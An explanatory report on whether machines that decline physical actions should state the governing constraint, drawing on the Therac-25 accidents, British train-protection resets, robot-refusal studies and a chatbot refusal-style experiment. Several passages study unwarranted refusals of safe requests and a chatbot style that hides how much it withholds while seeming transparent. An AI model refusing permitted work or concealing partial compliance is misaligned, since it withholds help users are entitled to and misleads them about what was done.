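# Should a machine that declines a physical action name the constraint that stopped it?

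## How machines decline physical actions and what they can say about it

In this report, "refusal" covers any case in which a machine declines or delays a physical action that a person has requested or started. Delays count because the person at the machine often cannot tell a delay from an outright refusal until the machine moves again.

Robots, trains and drug orders all supply examples. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's planning model for robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. On many trains, a driver can call for power while a door is still open, and the motors will not respond until the door closes. The drug order comes from North Carolina, where a 2017 law limits a patient's first opioid prescription to five days' supply for acute pain and seven after surgery. Blackburn, Joniak-Grant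 and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, interviewed 38 prescribers and 14 hospital administrators about it. One prescriber described ordering software that flags the order, names the law and its limit, and asks for a yes or no on compliance before the order can go through. (A drug order is a step removed from a physical action, since somebody still has to dispense the drug. But researchers have counted how often clinicians set such refusals aside, and for robots that kind of data is scarce.)

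Each refusal has a governing constraint, which is the rule, limit or condition that caused it. The cited constraint is the one the machine tells the person about, which may not be the governing one. A release condition is a change that would allow the machine to go ahead, such as the bystander leaving, the door closing or the prescriber shortening the supply. When a machine shows a limit without its source, people may guess the source and get it wrong. One prescriber interviewed by Blackburn and colleagues had believed for a while that the law allowed only a three-day supply for acute pain, because the hospital's order page filled in three days by default.

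### Stops and the ways past them

ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other device that prevents hazardous machine functions from operating under specified conditions, generally as long as a guard is not closed. Opening an interlocked guard while the machine is running also triggers a stop command. The word "interlock" can also describe logic that does the same job, such as the circuit that links a train's motors to its doors. A safety filter is similar. It is software that checks each command and changes or blocks it only when the command would break a limit.

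A robot can also stop because a trained model judges that it should. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that stop work when people enter their operating area, and adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A bystander can't tell this kind of stop from the others, because all they see is that the arm has stopped moving.

"Hard stop" and "soft stop" describe what a person can do after a machine declines an action. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018), a soft stop usually requires only that the user acknowledge an alert before proceeding. A hard stop blocks the action, or permits it only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist. Blackburn and colleagues use "hard stop" more loosely, for any alert that demands a response, even a single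 click on "yes", and the administrators they interviewed often confused the two terms. The stricter usage is more useful for physical machines because it shows whether one person, alone and in a hurry, can get past the refusal.

There are three ways past, and they differ a lot in what they leave behind:

- An override is proceeding despite the refusal by a route that the system provides, such as a confirmation button or a supervisor's code.
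- A bypass disables or deceives the device that enforces the constraint. ISO's word is "defeat", and its list of readily available tools includes coins, keys, adhesive tape, string and wire.
- A workaround reaches the blocked result by another route and leaves the device intact, as when workers carry by hand what the robot would not lift.

An override normally covers one action, but tape over a guard switch stays in place for the next shift, whose workers may not know about it.

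### Five grounds for saying no

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets out five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a directive, and the failure of any one is a ground for rejecting it. Briggs and Scheutz phrase them as questions the robot would ask itself about a requested action X. Most of the illustrations below come from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026).

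1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X? A kitchen robot may have no plan on file for the dish that its owner wants.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X, now or normally? An assistant with an empty battery cannot fetch a sandwich.
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now? A nurse robot leaves a request for water because a patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest.
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X for this person? A cleaning robot leaves a spill that the schedule assigns to another robot.
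5. Normative permissibility: would X violate a principle? A robot taxi declines an illegal U-turn on an empty street.

Briggs and Scheutz built a small demonstration in which a robot at the edge of a table declines to walk forward. Their program gives a bare "Sorry, I cannot do that" only when it has no recorded reason for the failure.

The list leaves out cases where the machine should ask a question instead of refusing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) describes eight situations in which a robot should withhold action. Several involve ambiguous instructions, such as "Move that over there" with no gesture or earlier conversation to show what "that" is. Robot planning models are bad at withholding action by default. The best model tested did so on 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions that called for it. A planner made for robots did so on 16.5%, although better prompting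 raised that planner's rate to 93.6%.

The opposite error is the unwarranted refusal, where the robot declines an action that would have been safe and permitted. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns penalty points to both errors and to asking for clarification. Executing an unsafe instruction scores 20 points, refusing a clear one scores 4, asking about a clear one scores 1 and asking about an unsafe one scores 2. The robot then takes the option with the lowest expected penalty. If it judges an instruction 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for executing, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so it asks. With only those two possibilities, it executes when the chance of "clear" is above 18/19 (about 95%) and refuses when it is below 40%. Derner states explicitly that the points express a preference and do not estimate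 real harm. An operator who minds needless refusals more can raise the penalty for them so that the robot refuses less.

### The 34 kg crate

Suppose a warehouse supervisor asks a robot to move a 34 kg crate, but the robot's rated limit is 25 kg. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) presented human raters with a scene in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. Some robot models already receive such limits in plain language. In one test in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on Google's robot models, the model is told that each arm can carry 10 kg, that anything between 10 and 20 kg needs both arms, and that it cannot lift more than 20 kg. The user then asks it to point to the items that meet those constraints.

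The robot in the warehouse could respond in at least five ways:

1. It stops and gives no message.
2. "I can't do that."
3. "Safety limit."
4. "My rated limit is 25 kg. This crate weighs 34 kg."
5. "My rated limit is 25 kg and this crate weighs 34 kg. I can move it if you take out at least 9 kg, or I can bring a dolly."

After the silent stop, the supervisor does not know whether the robot has refused, crashed or failed to hear. If the robot says "I can't do that", the supervisor knows it has refused, but not on which of the five grounds. "Safety limit" suggests the ground is permissibility, but the limit could concern weight, speed or a person standing too close, so the supervisor might waste ten minutes clearing the aisle when the problem is weight.

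The fourth reply is the first that the supervisor can check. If the label on the crate reads 20 kg, something is wrong with the robot's measurement, and the supervisor knows to investigate it. An impatient supervisor could also learn from the reply which reading to falsify. The reply doesn't explain why the limit is 25 kg. The motors might manage 34 kg once, since ratings usually leave a margin, so the refusal is partly about what the robot can do and partly about what it is allowed to do. The margin may protect the robot's joints or the feet of people nearby.

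The fifth reply adds a release condition and an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai call a refusal that comes with a safe alternative a constructive refusal. Their example ("I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly to move it") contains no figures, so a reply can offer an alternative without stating the exact limit. An experiment that compared only the first reply with the fifth could not show whether the limit or the alternative caused any difference between them.

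### What counts as a good result

Trust is a person's readiness to rely on the machine, including on its refusals. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the machine is right. For example, a supervisor's trust is calibrated if nine in ten of a robot's refusals are correct and the supervisor believes about nine in ten of them. If the load sensor then drifts until only half the refusals are correct, but the supervisor still believes nine in ten, trust is too high and crates light enough to lift are left standing. Misplaced trust is more dangerous when the robot agrees to a lift it should have declined.

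A rise in trust is therefore not a success by itself. A precise figure such as "34 kg" may make the robot sound competent whether or not its sensor works, and a questionnaire that measures only trust would not distinguish the two cases. Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation of a robot and a human partner accounts for this by reducing the robot's reward when the partner's trust falls below or rises above a narrow band.

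An override is justified when the refusal was unwarranted, or when holding back would do more harm than going ahead. It is unjustified when the constraint was right and the person went ahead anyway. If the crate really weighs 20 kg, for example, a supervisor who overrides the refusal has corrected a mistake. Many overrides of hospital software are justified. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites earlier findings that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug safety alerts and that many order-entry alerts were not clinically relevant. It also mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert meant for hospital admissions that appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the patient's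 record.

An override rate means little until someone has checked whether the refusals were correct. If a new message halves the overrides in a warehouse, supervisors may be forcing fewer dangerous lifts, or they may be accepting more refusals caused by a bad sensor.

Bypasses are easier to judge than workarounds, because a person who bypasses a constraint removes its protection from later lifts, even if they have a good reason for today's. Fetching a dolly is a good workaround, but two tired people carrying 34 kg down a staircase may be taking a worse risk than the one the robot avoided.

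### Three views and where they part

The first view is that the machine should name the exact constraint, because people can then check the refusal, fix the cause and judge whether an override makes sense. Slavkovik and colleagues hold a strong form of this view, calling it meaningless to build machines that can refuse but can't give considered reasons. In *Why and how robots should say 'no'* (2021), Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue more generally that the phrasing of a rejection matters.

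The second view is that the machine should say little and offer a usable alternative, because the supervisor wants the crate moved, and a detailed reason can be wrong, slow to read or useful to someone who wants to cheat.

The third view is that a refusal's wording matters less than the number of needless refusals and what people gain by getting round them, so designers should work on those first. ISO devotes a separate clause to design that minimises the motivation to defeat an interlock.

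These views can overlap in practice (the fifth reply would please the first two camps), but they part on four questions of fact and policy:

1. Can the machine tell which constraint stopped it? If it often cannot, an exact reason may be exactly wrong.
2. Does a stated reason raise trust, and does the machine deserve the trust it gains?
3. Do explanations still work when refusals are frequent, or do people stop reading them?
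4. Who may lift a constraint once the reason is known? The supervisor might fairly accept a risk to the robot's joints, and has a much weaker claim to accept one on behalf of a colleague in the next aisle.

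## The case for naming the exact constraint

The case for naming the constraint starts with the person who must decide what to do after a machine stops. If the machine gives no reason, that person has to guess. People usually assume the same harmless cause as the last few stops, and they are usually right, because most stops are harmless. But on the rare occasion when the machine stopped for a serious reason, they guess wrong and restart it into the danger.

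A more specific message can be useful even if it is usually a false alarm, provided that people can tell it apart from the routine ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one stop in 1,000 is dangerous. If the same message appears at every stop, the chance of danger each time is still one in 1,000, and hardly anyone will walk across a building many times a day to check on odds like that. Now suppose a more specific message appears at every dangerous stop and at one harmless stop in 100. Out of 100,000 stops, it would appear at all 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. When it appears, there is about a one in eleven chance that something is badly wrong, which is worth walking over to check.

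### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine, made by the Canadian company AECL, that treated patients with either X-rays or an electron beam. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) describe an accident on 21 March 1986 at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. An operator had typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for "e", for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. After a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54".

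A sheet on the side of the machine listed the error as "dose input 2", and the hospital had no document explaining what that meant. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The operator had requested 202 units, and the screen showed a dose of 6. It also showed "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem, and she pressed "P" to proceed.

The patient was alone in a shielded room, and the operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The first pulse had felt to him like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to get help when she pressed the key. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died of complications five months later.

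Operators normally pressed "P". *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, describes two ways the Therac-25 could shut down. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause", a soft stop in the sense used here, needed only that one key, which the operator could use up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to a US Food and Drug Administration memorandum, the operator's manual did not mention the codes, the maintenance manual listed them without explanation, and nothing in either suggested that a malfunction could put a patient at risk.

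Harmless pauses were also very common. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was almost impossible.

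The vague code also hampered the investigation. The hospital's physicist found the machine's calibration within specifications, nobody understood the message, and staff treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. AECL's engineers spent a day on tests without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly explained that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same code. She heard a loud noise over the intercom, which was working this time, and ran in to find the patient moaning for help. The physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once, and within days he and the operator had worked out that editing the prescription quickly triggered the fault. The patient died three weeks after the treatment. If the first message had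 stated that the dose might be far too high, the hospital would have had a reason in March to suspect an overdose, whatever AECL's engineers believed.

The case has limits as evidence. The first pulse came before any message, so no wording could have prevented it. The screen also gave the operator one very specific piece of information, the 6 units out of 202, and it was wrong. The instruments that measured the dose had saturated because the radiation exceeded their range, and the program had no warning for that condition. If AECL had replaced "Malfunction 54" with plain words based on the same instruments, the screen might have read "underdose, 6 of 202 units delivered", and pressing "P" would have looked even more sensible. The technician's version, "too high or too low", was less precise but would have been much more useful. A message should therefore be only as exact as the machine's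 measurements justify, and machines that cite the wrong constraint are a serious problem for the first view.

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students made editing mistakes. The machine gave no useful reason for these stops, but its independent protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. This counts against the first view, because an unexplained stop that nobody could dismiss protected patients better than the Therac-25's code did. But the stops had occurred since the university acquired the machine, and nobody traced them to the software until Frank Borger, a physicist there, heard about the Tyler accidents and investigated. A more informative message might have exposed the bug sooner.

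### Trains that drove on

The Therac-25 had several faults, and two patients are weak evidence for a general rule. British trains provide a larger record. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal. While the signal is red, transmitters between the rails emit radio waves, and a receiver on any train that crosses them triggers the brakes. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy document from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, cites estimates that TPWS removed about 85% of the main-line risk from trains passing red signals.

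Once the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) has stopped a train, the rule book requires the driver to contact the signaller immediately, but the equipment does not enforce this. On the original version, the brakes release after about a minute if the driver has pressed an acknowledgement button, and the driver can then take power again. Some drivers reset the system and drove on without speaking to anyone, which the industry calls "reset and continue". *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), by an industry body called the Train Protection Strategy Group, reports 41 such events up to the end of 2014. That was 4.4% of the 929 occasions on which TPWS had stopped a train that passed a red signal.

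One of the 41 happened at Purley, south of London, on 18 August 2006. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes it almost second by second in *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007). A freight driver with 36 years' experience had pushed a train of empty wagons out of a yard and into platform 4. He stopped with his cab 12.9 m short of his signal, which he could not see from there because it hung on a gantry 5 m above the rails. He could see the signal for platform 5, which was at his eye level. When that signal turned green for a passenger train, he mistook it for his own and pulled away.

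TPWS stopped the freight train 35 m past the red signal. The driver took out the key that activates the cab controls, put it back in, and was moving again in less than a minute. Meanwhile a passenger train had started towards the same stretch of track. Its driver saw the danger and braked from about 12 mph while still in the platform. The freight train ran through a set of points that the signaller had set for the passenger train, damaged them slightly, and carried on until the signaller turned another signal red about 1.5 km further on. Nobody was hurt, but the freight driver only learned that he had passed a red signal when he telephoned from there.

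According to RAIB, the driver knew that TPWS had stopped him but not why. He had experienced two earlier activations at Purley that he regarded as false, and RAIB could not establish what had caused them. He expected another, so before moving into the platform he pressed a button that suppresses part of the system for 60 seconds. The suppression timed out before he reached the red signal; otherwise TPWS would not have braked the train. After the stop, he could see green signals on the line ahead and concluded that this activation was false too. RAIB lists three main causes of the reset: probable confusion from his earlier use of the button, his belief that the green signal was his, and his poor understanding of TPWS. It adds that he thought the approved reset procedure was too slow.

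A message stating that the train had passed a red signal would have contradicted the belief the driver was acting on. He might still have dismissed it, because the signals ahead of him were green and he had experienced false alarms. But he would have known what to ask the signaller. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) recommended that the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) specifically identify passing a red signal as the cause, where reasonably practicable.

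The same freight company had two other such events that year. At Newport in May, the driver had also misread a signal. He did not notice the TPWS light flashing and apparently never considered TPWS as the reason for the braking. At Reading in July, the driver realised he had passed a red signal but drove on because he believed he should move his train somewhere safer. An exact reason could have helped at Newport and at Purley, but the Reading driver already knew the reason and needed an instruction to stay where he was and call.

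The existing display did not lead every driver to make the same error, either. In 2002 TPWS had stopped another driver who misread the same pair of signals at Purley, and he had not driven on.

### One light for three causes

Part of the trouble was that the same red light on the original TPWS panel flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, gone too fast over a sensor, or braked because the driver was late acknowledging a warning horn from the older Automatic Warning System. No sound distinguished the first cause from the others. On many older trains, the panel was also outside the driver's main field of vision.

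RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, tried to help drivers diagnose brake applications correctly. Its project *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, which ended in 2007, produced a prototype control unit that raised the average share of correct diagnoses in simulator tests from 65% to 92%. *A train driving simulator experiment to investigate driver fault diagnosis* (Gibson, Halliday and colleagues, 2007) describes tests of several variants of the display, which measured drivers' workload as well as their accuracy. RSSB's project summary gives the percentages without the number of drivers, so it is hard to say how precise they are. The gain is still large, since wrong diagnoses fell by roughly three quarters, from 35% to 8%.

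A second project, RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, ran from 2007 to 2009 and compared further panels. A design with three indicator lights came out best on human-factors grounds. It distinguishes the causes and adds spoken warnings when a train passes a red signal or goes too fast. A short project in 2010, RSSB's *TPWS audible warnings*, worked on the sounds. The new panel also prevents drivers from releasing the brakes by switching the cab off and on again, as the driver had done at Purley. If drivers with this panel drive on less often, the reason may therefore be either the better explanation or the loss of that shortcut.

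Not every train got the three-light panel. In July 2007 RSSB's board decided that it was not reasonably practicable to make RAIB's two proposed changes compulsory through the industry's standards. The industry later required the panel on new trains and let the owners and operators of existing trains decide whether to fit it. Thales, which makes TPWS equipment, advertises a unit whose announcements and panel alerts tell the driver about the brake application. They also give advice on what to do, which the driver at Reading lacked.

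### From diagnosis to behaviour

Drivers correctly identified the cause 92% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether they then responded correctly by staying put and calling the signaller.

Drivers in the simulator misdiagnosed 35% of brake applications on the old panel, while in service only 4.4% of interventions at red signals ended with a driver resetting and carrying on. The comparison is rough, because the simulator tests were not limited to red signals and real drivers have more to distract them. But it suggests that most drivers who misread the light still did the right thing, presumably because the rule is the same whatever the cause.

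The Train Protection Strategy Group's document reports that when one railway company first simulated Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) scenarios in training, some drivers did not realise that TPWS had applied the brakes. A clearer panel might prevent that mistake. Other drivers shut down the controls and reopened them, pressed the override button or switched the system off. The document attributes these errors less to ignorance of the rules than to a failure to recognise when to apply them.

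Another operator began to read every TPWS and Automatic Warning System brake application from the trains' recorders, and found that drivers had left many unreported. After it introduced daily monitoring and a consistent procedure for investigating each one, unreported brake applications fell practically to zero. Failing to report is a milder fault than driving on past a red signal, but this result fits the third view, that incentives matter more than wording, better than it fits the first.

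The rate of reset-and-continue events did fall. The group's document counts 30 of them up to the end of 2008, which leaves 11 for the following six years. If interventions came at their ten-year average of 0.2 a day, the rate was about 6% before 2009 and about 2.5% afterwards. Too much else changed for the panel to take the credit. The industry had simplified the reporting rules in 2005, issued new training material and cut the number of brake applications that drivers considered unnecessary. (Frequent false alarms weaken any message, however well worded.)

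In 2025 ORR still listed "reset and go" among the remaining risks on the main line. It noted that the latest equipment reduces the risk but that only some operators have introduced newer versions, and it gave no count of recent events. Signals passed at danger, which create the occasions for "reset and go", rose 6% to 306 in 2024/25, according to RSSB. ORR also reports that since the 1999 safety regulations came into force, nobody has died on the main line because a train passed a red signal, so the rail evidence concerns dangerous behaviour and not deaths.

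Knowing the exact reason is probably more valuable in a warehouse than on the railway. Train drivers have formal training, a rule that covers every TPWS stop and a signaller they can phone. The supervisor with the 34 kg crate may have none of these, so a wrong guess about the cause is more likely to lead to a wrong action. This is an inference, and no one has run the rail experiment on supervisors and robots.

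### Correcting the machine

At Purley the machine was right, but a stated reason can also help when the machine is missing a fact. The standard example is the robot at the edge of the table, and Briggs and Scheutz give the rest of that exchange in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*. When the experimenter tells the 23-inch-tall humanoid robot to walk forward, it replies that it cannot because there is no support ahead. The experimenter repeats the command, and the robot replies that walking forward is unsafe. The experimenter then promises, "I will catch you." The robot agrees, and at the next command it walks off the table into the experimenter's arms.

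The experimenter had information that the robot's sonar could not supply, and the robot's first reply showed which information was relevant. "Sorry, I cannot do that" would have left the experimenter guessing, like the supervisor with the crate. The robot never stated a release condition, but the experimenter worked one out from the missing support. Exact reasons have this advantage over a fixed menu of alternatives because they let people propose solutions that the machine didn't offer.

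People can correct a machine's refusal only if the machine can use what they tell it. Briggs and Scheutz point out that their robot depends on explicit knowledge of social and causal concepts. Its program needed some way to connect a promise to catch it with the danger of a fall. If a supervisor offers to put a crate on a trolley and the robot's software has no concept of trolleys, the robot will go on refusing, although the supervisor may still fetch the trolley without the robot. The exchange about catching the robot is also a demonstration with no comparison group, so it shows that correction is possible but not how often it would happen.

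The same article describes a hypothetical case in which the passenger is mistaken. A man who is late for a meeting tells his self-driving car to go faster. The car has slowed for black ice, which he hasn't noticed because he is reading his notes. It obeys and crashes. A reply that mentioned the ice would have given him the one fact he lacked. Nobody can know in advance whether the person or the sensor will be mistaken, but an exact reason helps in both cases because it gives the person something definite to check.

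### Promises that turn out to be false

Briggs and Scheutz admit that "I will catch you" could have been a lie. Their robot could sense a hazard ahead and little else, so a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. They also imagine a disgruntled employee who understands an industrial robot's limited senses, tricks it into causing havoc and makes the result look like a malfunction. A robot that names its constraint makes such deception easier, because it tells the employee what to lie about.

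The best reply is that stating a reason and accepting a promise are separate design decisions. The table robot did both, and the danger came from accepting the promise. In the crate example, the robot states the crate's weight and its own limit, and the supervisor answers that the heavy parts are out. The robot can weigh the crate again instead of taking the supervisor's word. Lying gains very little when a machine can measure the release condition for itself.

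Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for the objection than lies are. The driver at Purley believed he had a green signal, so if TPWS had required his assurance, he would have given a false one in good faith. The operator in Tyler could have said, just as honestly, that her patient had received too little radiation. Keeping the reason from them would not have prevented either mistake, and would have made both harder to discover. They needed a check that did not rely on their own beliefs.

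The railway's rule provides one. A driver whom TPWS has stopped must speak to the signaller, who has a separate source of information. At Purley the signaller saw from his panel that the freight train was moving when it should not have been. So the cab can tell the driver exactly what happened without letting the driver's word settle whether the train may go on. (Who should have that authority is a separate question.)

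The objection still partly holds when the machine cannot check the release condition and a mistake would hurt somebody else. For example, a robot arm stops because a person has walked behind a stack of boxes, out of its camera's view, and a colleague then says the person has left. The robot can still name the constraint, but it should not move on the colleague's word alone. If it has no other way to check, naming the exact reason will not be enough to restart the work.

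Some people will also falsify the measurement, for example by supporting a corner of the crate while the robot weighs it. A vague refusal gives a little protection against this, but probably not for long, because anyone who works beside a machine every day can learn what stops it by watching. Neither the rail record nor the table demonstration measures how often an explanation has taught someone to cheat.

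### What European law asks for

The European Union has written part of the first view into law. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces an older machinery directive, covers machines that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is meant to evolve by itself, fully or partly. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction published in 2023.

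The requirement is narrow. It would not apply to the original TPWS panel or a simple guard switch, since neither has logic that evolves. It appears among the ergonomic principles, whose stated purpose is to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It sets no standard for how exact the "why" must be, so "safety limit" might be enough. The wording also concerns planned actions, which fits a robot that is about to move better than one that has declined to, so a manufacturer could plausibly comply by explaining its robot's movements but not its refusals.

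## The case for a short refusal and a usable alternative

Supporters of a short refusal want a machine to say what it can do for the person rather than which rule stopped it. The reply "I can't lift that, but I can bring a dolly" omits the lifting limit and the crate's weight, but the supervisor can act on it at once.

There are four arguments for this view. A detailed reason takes attention that people in a hurry don't have. People can also bargain over a named rule or game a named threshold. Finally, a good alternative removes the reason to resist, because a supervisor whose crate is already on a dolly has little to argue about. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this last argument.

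### Words under time pressure

Briggs and colleagues hypothesize that only brief refusals will work when time is short, but they report no test of this. They also predict that only direct and clear refusals will work when a lot of harm is possible. Machines often stop people in situations that are both urgent and dangerous, so a message has to be both short and clear, unlike "Malfunction 54", which was short but unclear.

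People who want the constraint named can reply that an exact reason can be short. "Too heavy by 9 kg" is five words long, the same as "I can bring a dolly". A reply becomes slow when it includes the limit, the weight, the release condition and the alternative all at once. A machine could name the constraint in a few words and give the rest to anyone who asks.

Some of the 24 people interviewed for *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) wanted household robots to give a summary first and details on request when little was at stake, but to give the details straight away when a mistake would be costly or dangerous. They said this in an interview, though, not in a busy aisle. The benefit of a reason may also come later, once the rush is over. In a firefighting game run by Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), trust in a robot that declined to help fell about as far whether or not it explained itself,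 but recovered better when it did.

### Bargaining

The robot at the edge of the table gave a reason for refusing, heard a promise and then walked off the edge. Briggs and colleagues imagine a similar exchange in their version of an Isaac Asimov story set on Mercury. A robot declines to fetch selenium because caustic vapours might damage it. The engineer asks whether it could still finish the job, and it says it probably could. He then explains that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes.

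Briggs and colleagues present this as a conversation that goes well, and it does, because the refusal protected only the robot and the engineer knew something that mattered more. The same exchange would be alarming if the vapours threatened a colleague. As with the table robot, though, the danger would come from accepting the engineer's word, not from stating the reason.

People also push back without being invited to. Briggs and Scheutz ran an experiment, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, in which participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot had just finished building the red one. It knocked over the others when asked, but protested about the red tower, and eventually acted distressed. After three repeated requests it gave in. (A hidden experimenter controlled it throughout.)

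When the robot protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers to choose from picked one of them. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing. The protest therefore deterred many people, though many others presumably kept going until the robot complied. The experiment did not compare a stated reason with a bare "no", so it can't show which people argue with more. A robot that complies after enough requests will get more requests, however it words the refusal.

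An alternative can start a negotiation too. A supervisor who hears "I can bring a dolly" may well answer, "Just carry it as far as the door."

### Gaming the threshold

A person who knows that the limit is 25 kg knows how far to falsify the weight reading. This argument against naming the limit is most convincing when the number is only a proxy for the hazard. Suppose a robot arm slows down when somebody comes within 1.5 m. A worker who learns this might stand at 1.6 m all day, even when the arm is carrying something long enough to reach them.

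The crate is different because its weight is the hazard. A supervisor who unpacks it until the scale reads 24.9 kg has achieved the limit's purpose. The experiments on refusal styles did not measure cheating, so we have to look to the evidence on bypassed guards to judge whether people who know a rule more often use that knowledge to evade it.

A useful alternative also often reveals the limit. If the robot asks the supervisor to take out at least 9 kg, anyone who sees "34 kg" on the label can work out that the limit is 25 kg. To keep the limit secret, the robot would have to offer only the dolly, and the supervisor would lose the simplest fix.

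### Reasons and alternatives in chat

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared styles of refusal in chatbots. In the study, 480 people in the United States each put eight requests to chatbots and rated the replies on 7-point scales, giving 3,840 evaluations. The requests looked harmless, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. One participant might ask how to start a fire without matches as a camper, and another as a criminal who needs to burn evidence.

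Every participant received four full answers and four refusals, one in each of these styles:

- A direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- An explained refusal, which added a reason.
- A redirection, which declined and offered related, safer information.
- Partial compliance, which gave general information with nothing specific enough to act on, and did not mention that it was holding anything back.

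The averages below come from adding each style's estimated effect to the score for a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

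Offering people an alternative left them about as frustrated as explaining the refusal did. They should have been less frustrated if an alternative removed the reason to resist. People found the alternative slightly more helpful and the explanation much more transparent. Both did better than a flat refusal.

The experiment may understate the value of alternatives because the ones it tested were weak. They typically offered general resources on a safer topic, whereas a machine that suggests a dolly still helps the supervisor move the crate. The explanations were often weak too, since they mentioned possible harm without stating a limit and a measurement. No reply was designed to combine a reason with an alternative, so the experiment can't show whether the combination works better than either alone.

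Partial compliance did best by a wide margin, but partly because it hid the refusal. This weakens the result as support for saying little and offering something useful. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, partial compliance scored only 1.34 points below a full answer, while a direct refusal scored 4.18 below. They also rated it the most transparent of the four refusals, although the researchers had designed it to be vague, so people can evidently feel well informed when they aren't.

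The physical equivalent would be a robot that answers "Okay", moves the crate to the end of the aisle and leaves it there. Briggs and colleagues warn against robots that appear to accept a request but never carry it out, because people form a false picture of the robot and may stop trusting it once they notice. On a loading dock, someone may also plan the next lift expecting the crate to be there.

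The ratings are also limited as a guide to safety because participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. By this measure, the best response to the supervisor would be to lift the crate. However, Zheng and colleagues could not check that participants stayed in role.

### Repair or explanation?

Lee and colleagues studied a situation closer to physical action. Before the interviews, they ran an online experiment in which 162 people read about a household robot that could not do what somebody had asked. In one story, a user wants groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household has told the robot to keep things off it, so the robot puts the groceries on the table. They call this kind of substitute action a repair.

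Each participant read one of six stories in four versions, in random order. The table shows how the researchers classified the participants' written comments on each version.

| What the robot did | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, naming only the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
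| Repair, with reasons for the conflict and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction were higher in all three versions with a repair than when the robot did nothing. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the repair and how much from the explanation, because every repair came with some explanation and the robot that did nothing gave none.

The other three versions are more informative because the repair stayed the same while the explanation became fuller. Trust was significantly higher with either of the fuller explanations than with the vague one. The share of comments that called the robot's action appropriate rose by 29 percentage points. Since the action had not changed, at least part of that gain came from the explanation. One participant who had heard only that the request conflicted with existing rules asked, "what rules? Why?" Every participant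 saw all four versions, so the contrast may have made the vague one look worse than it would have alone.

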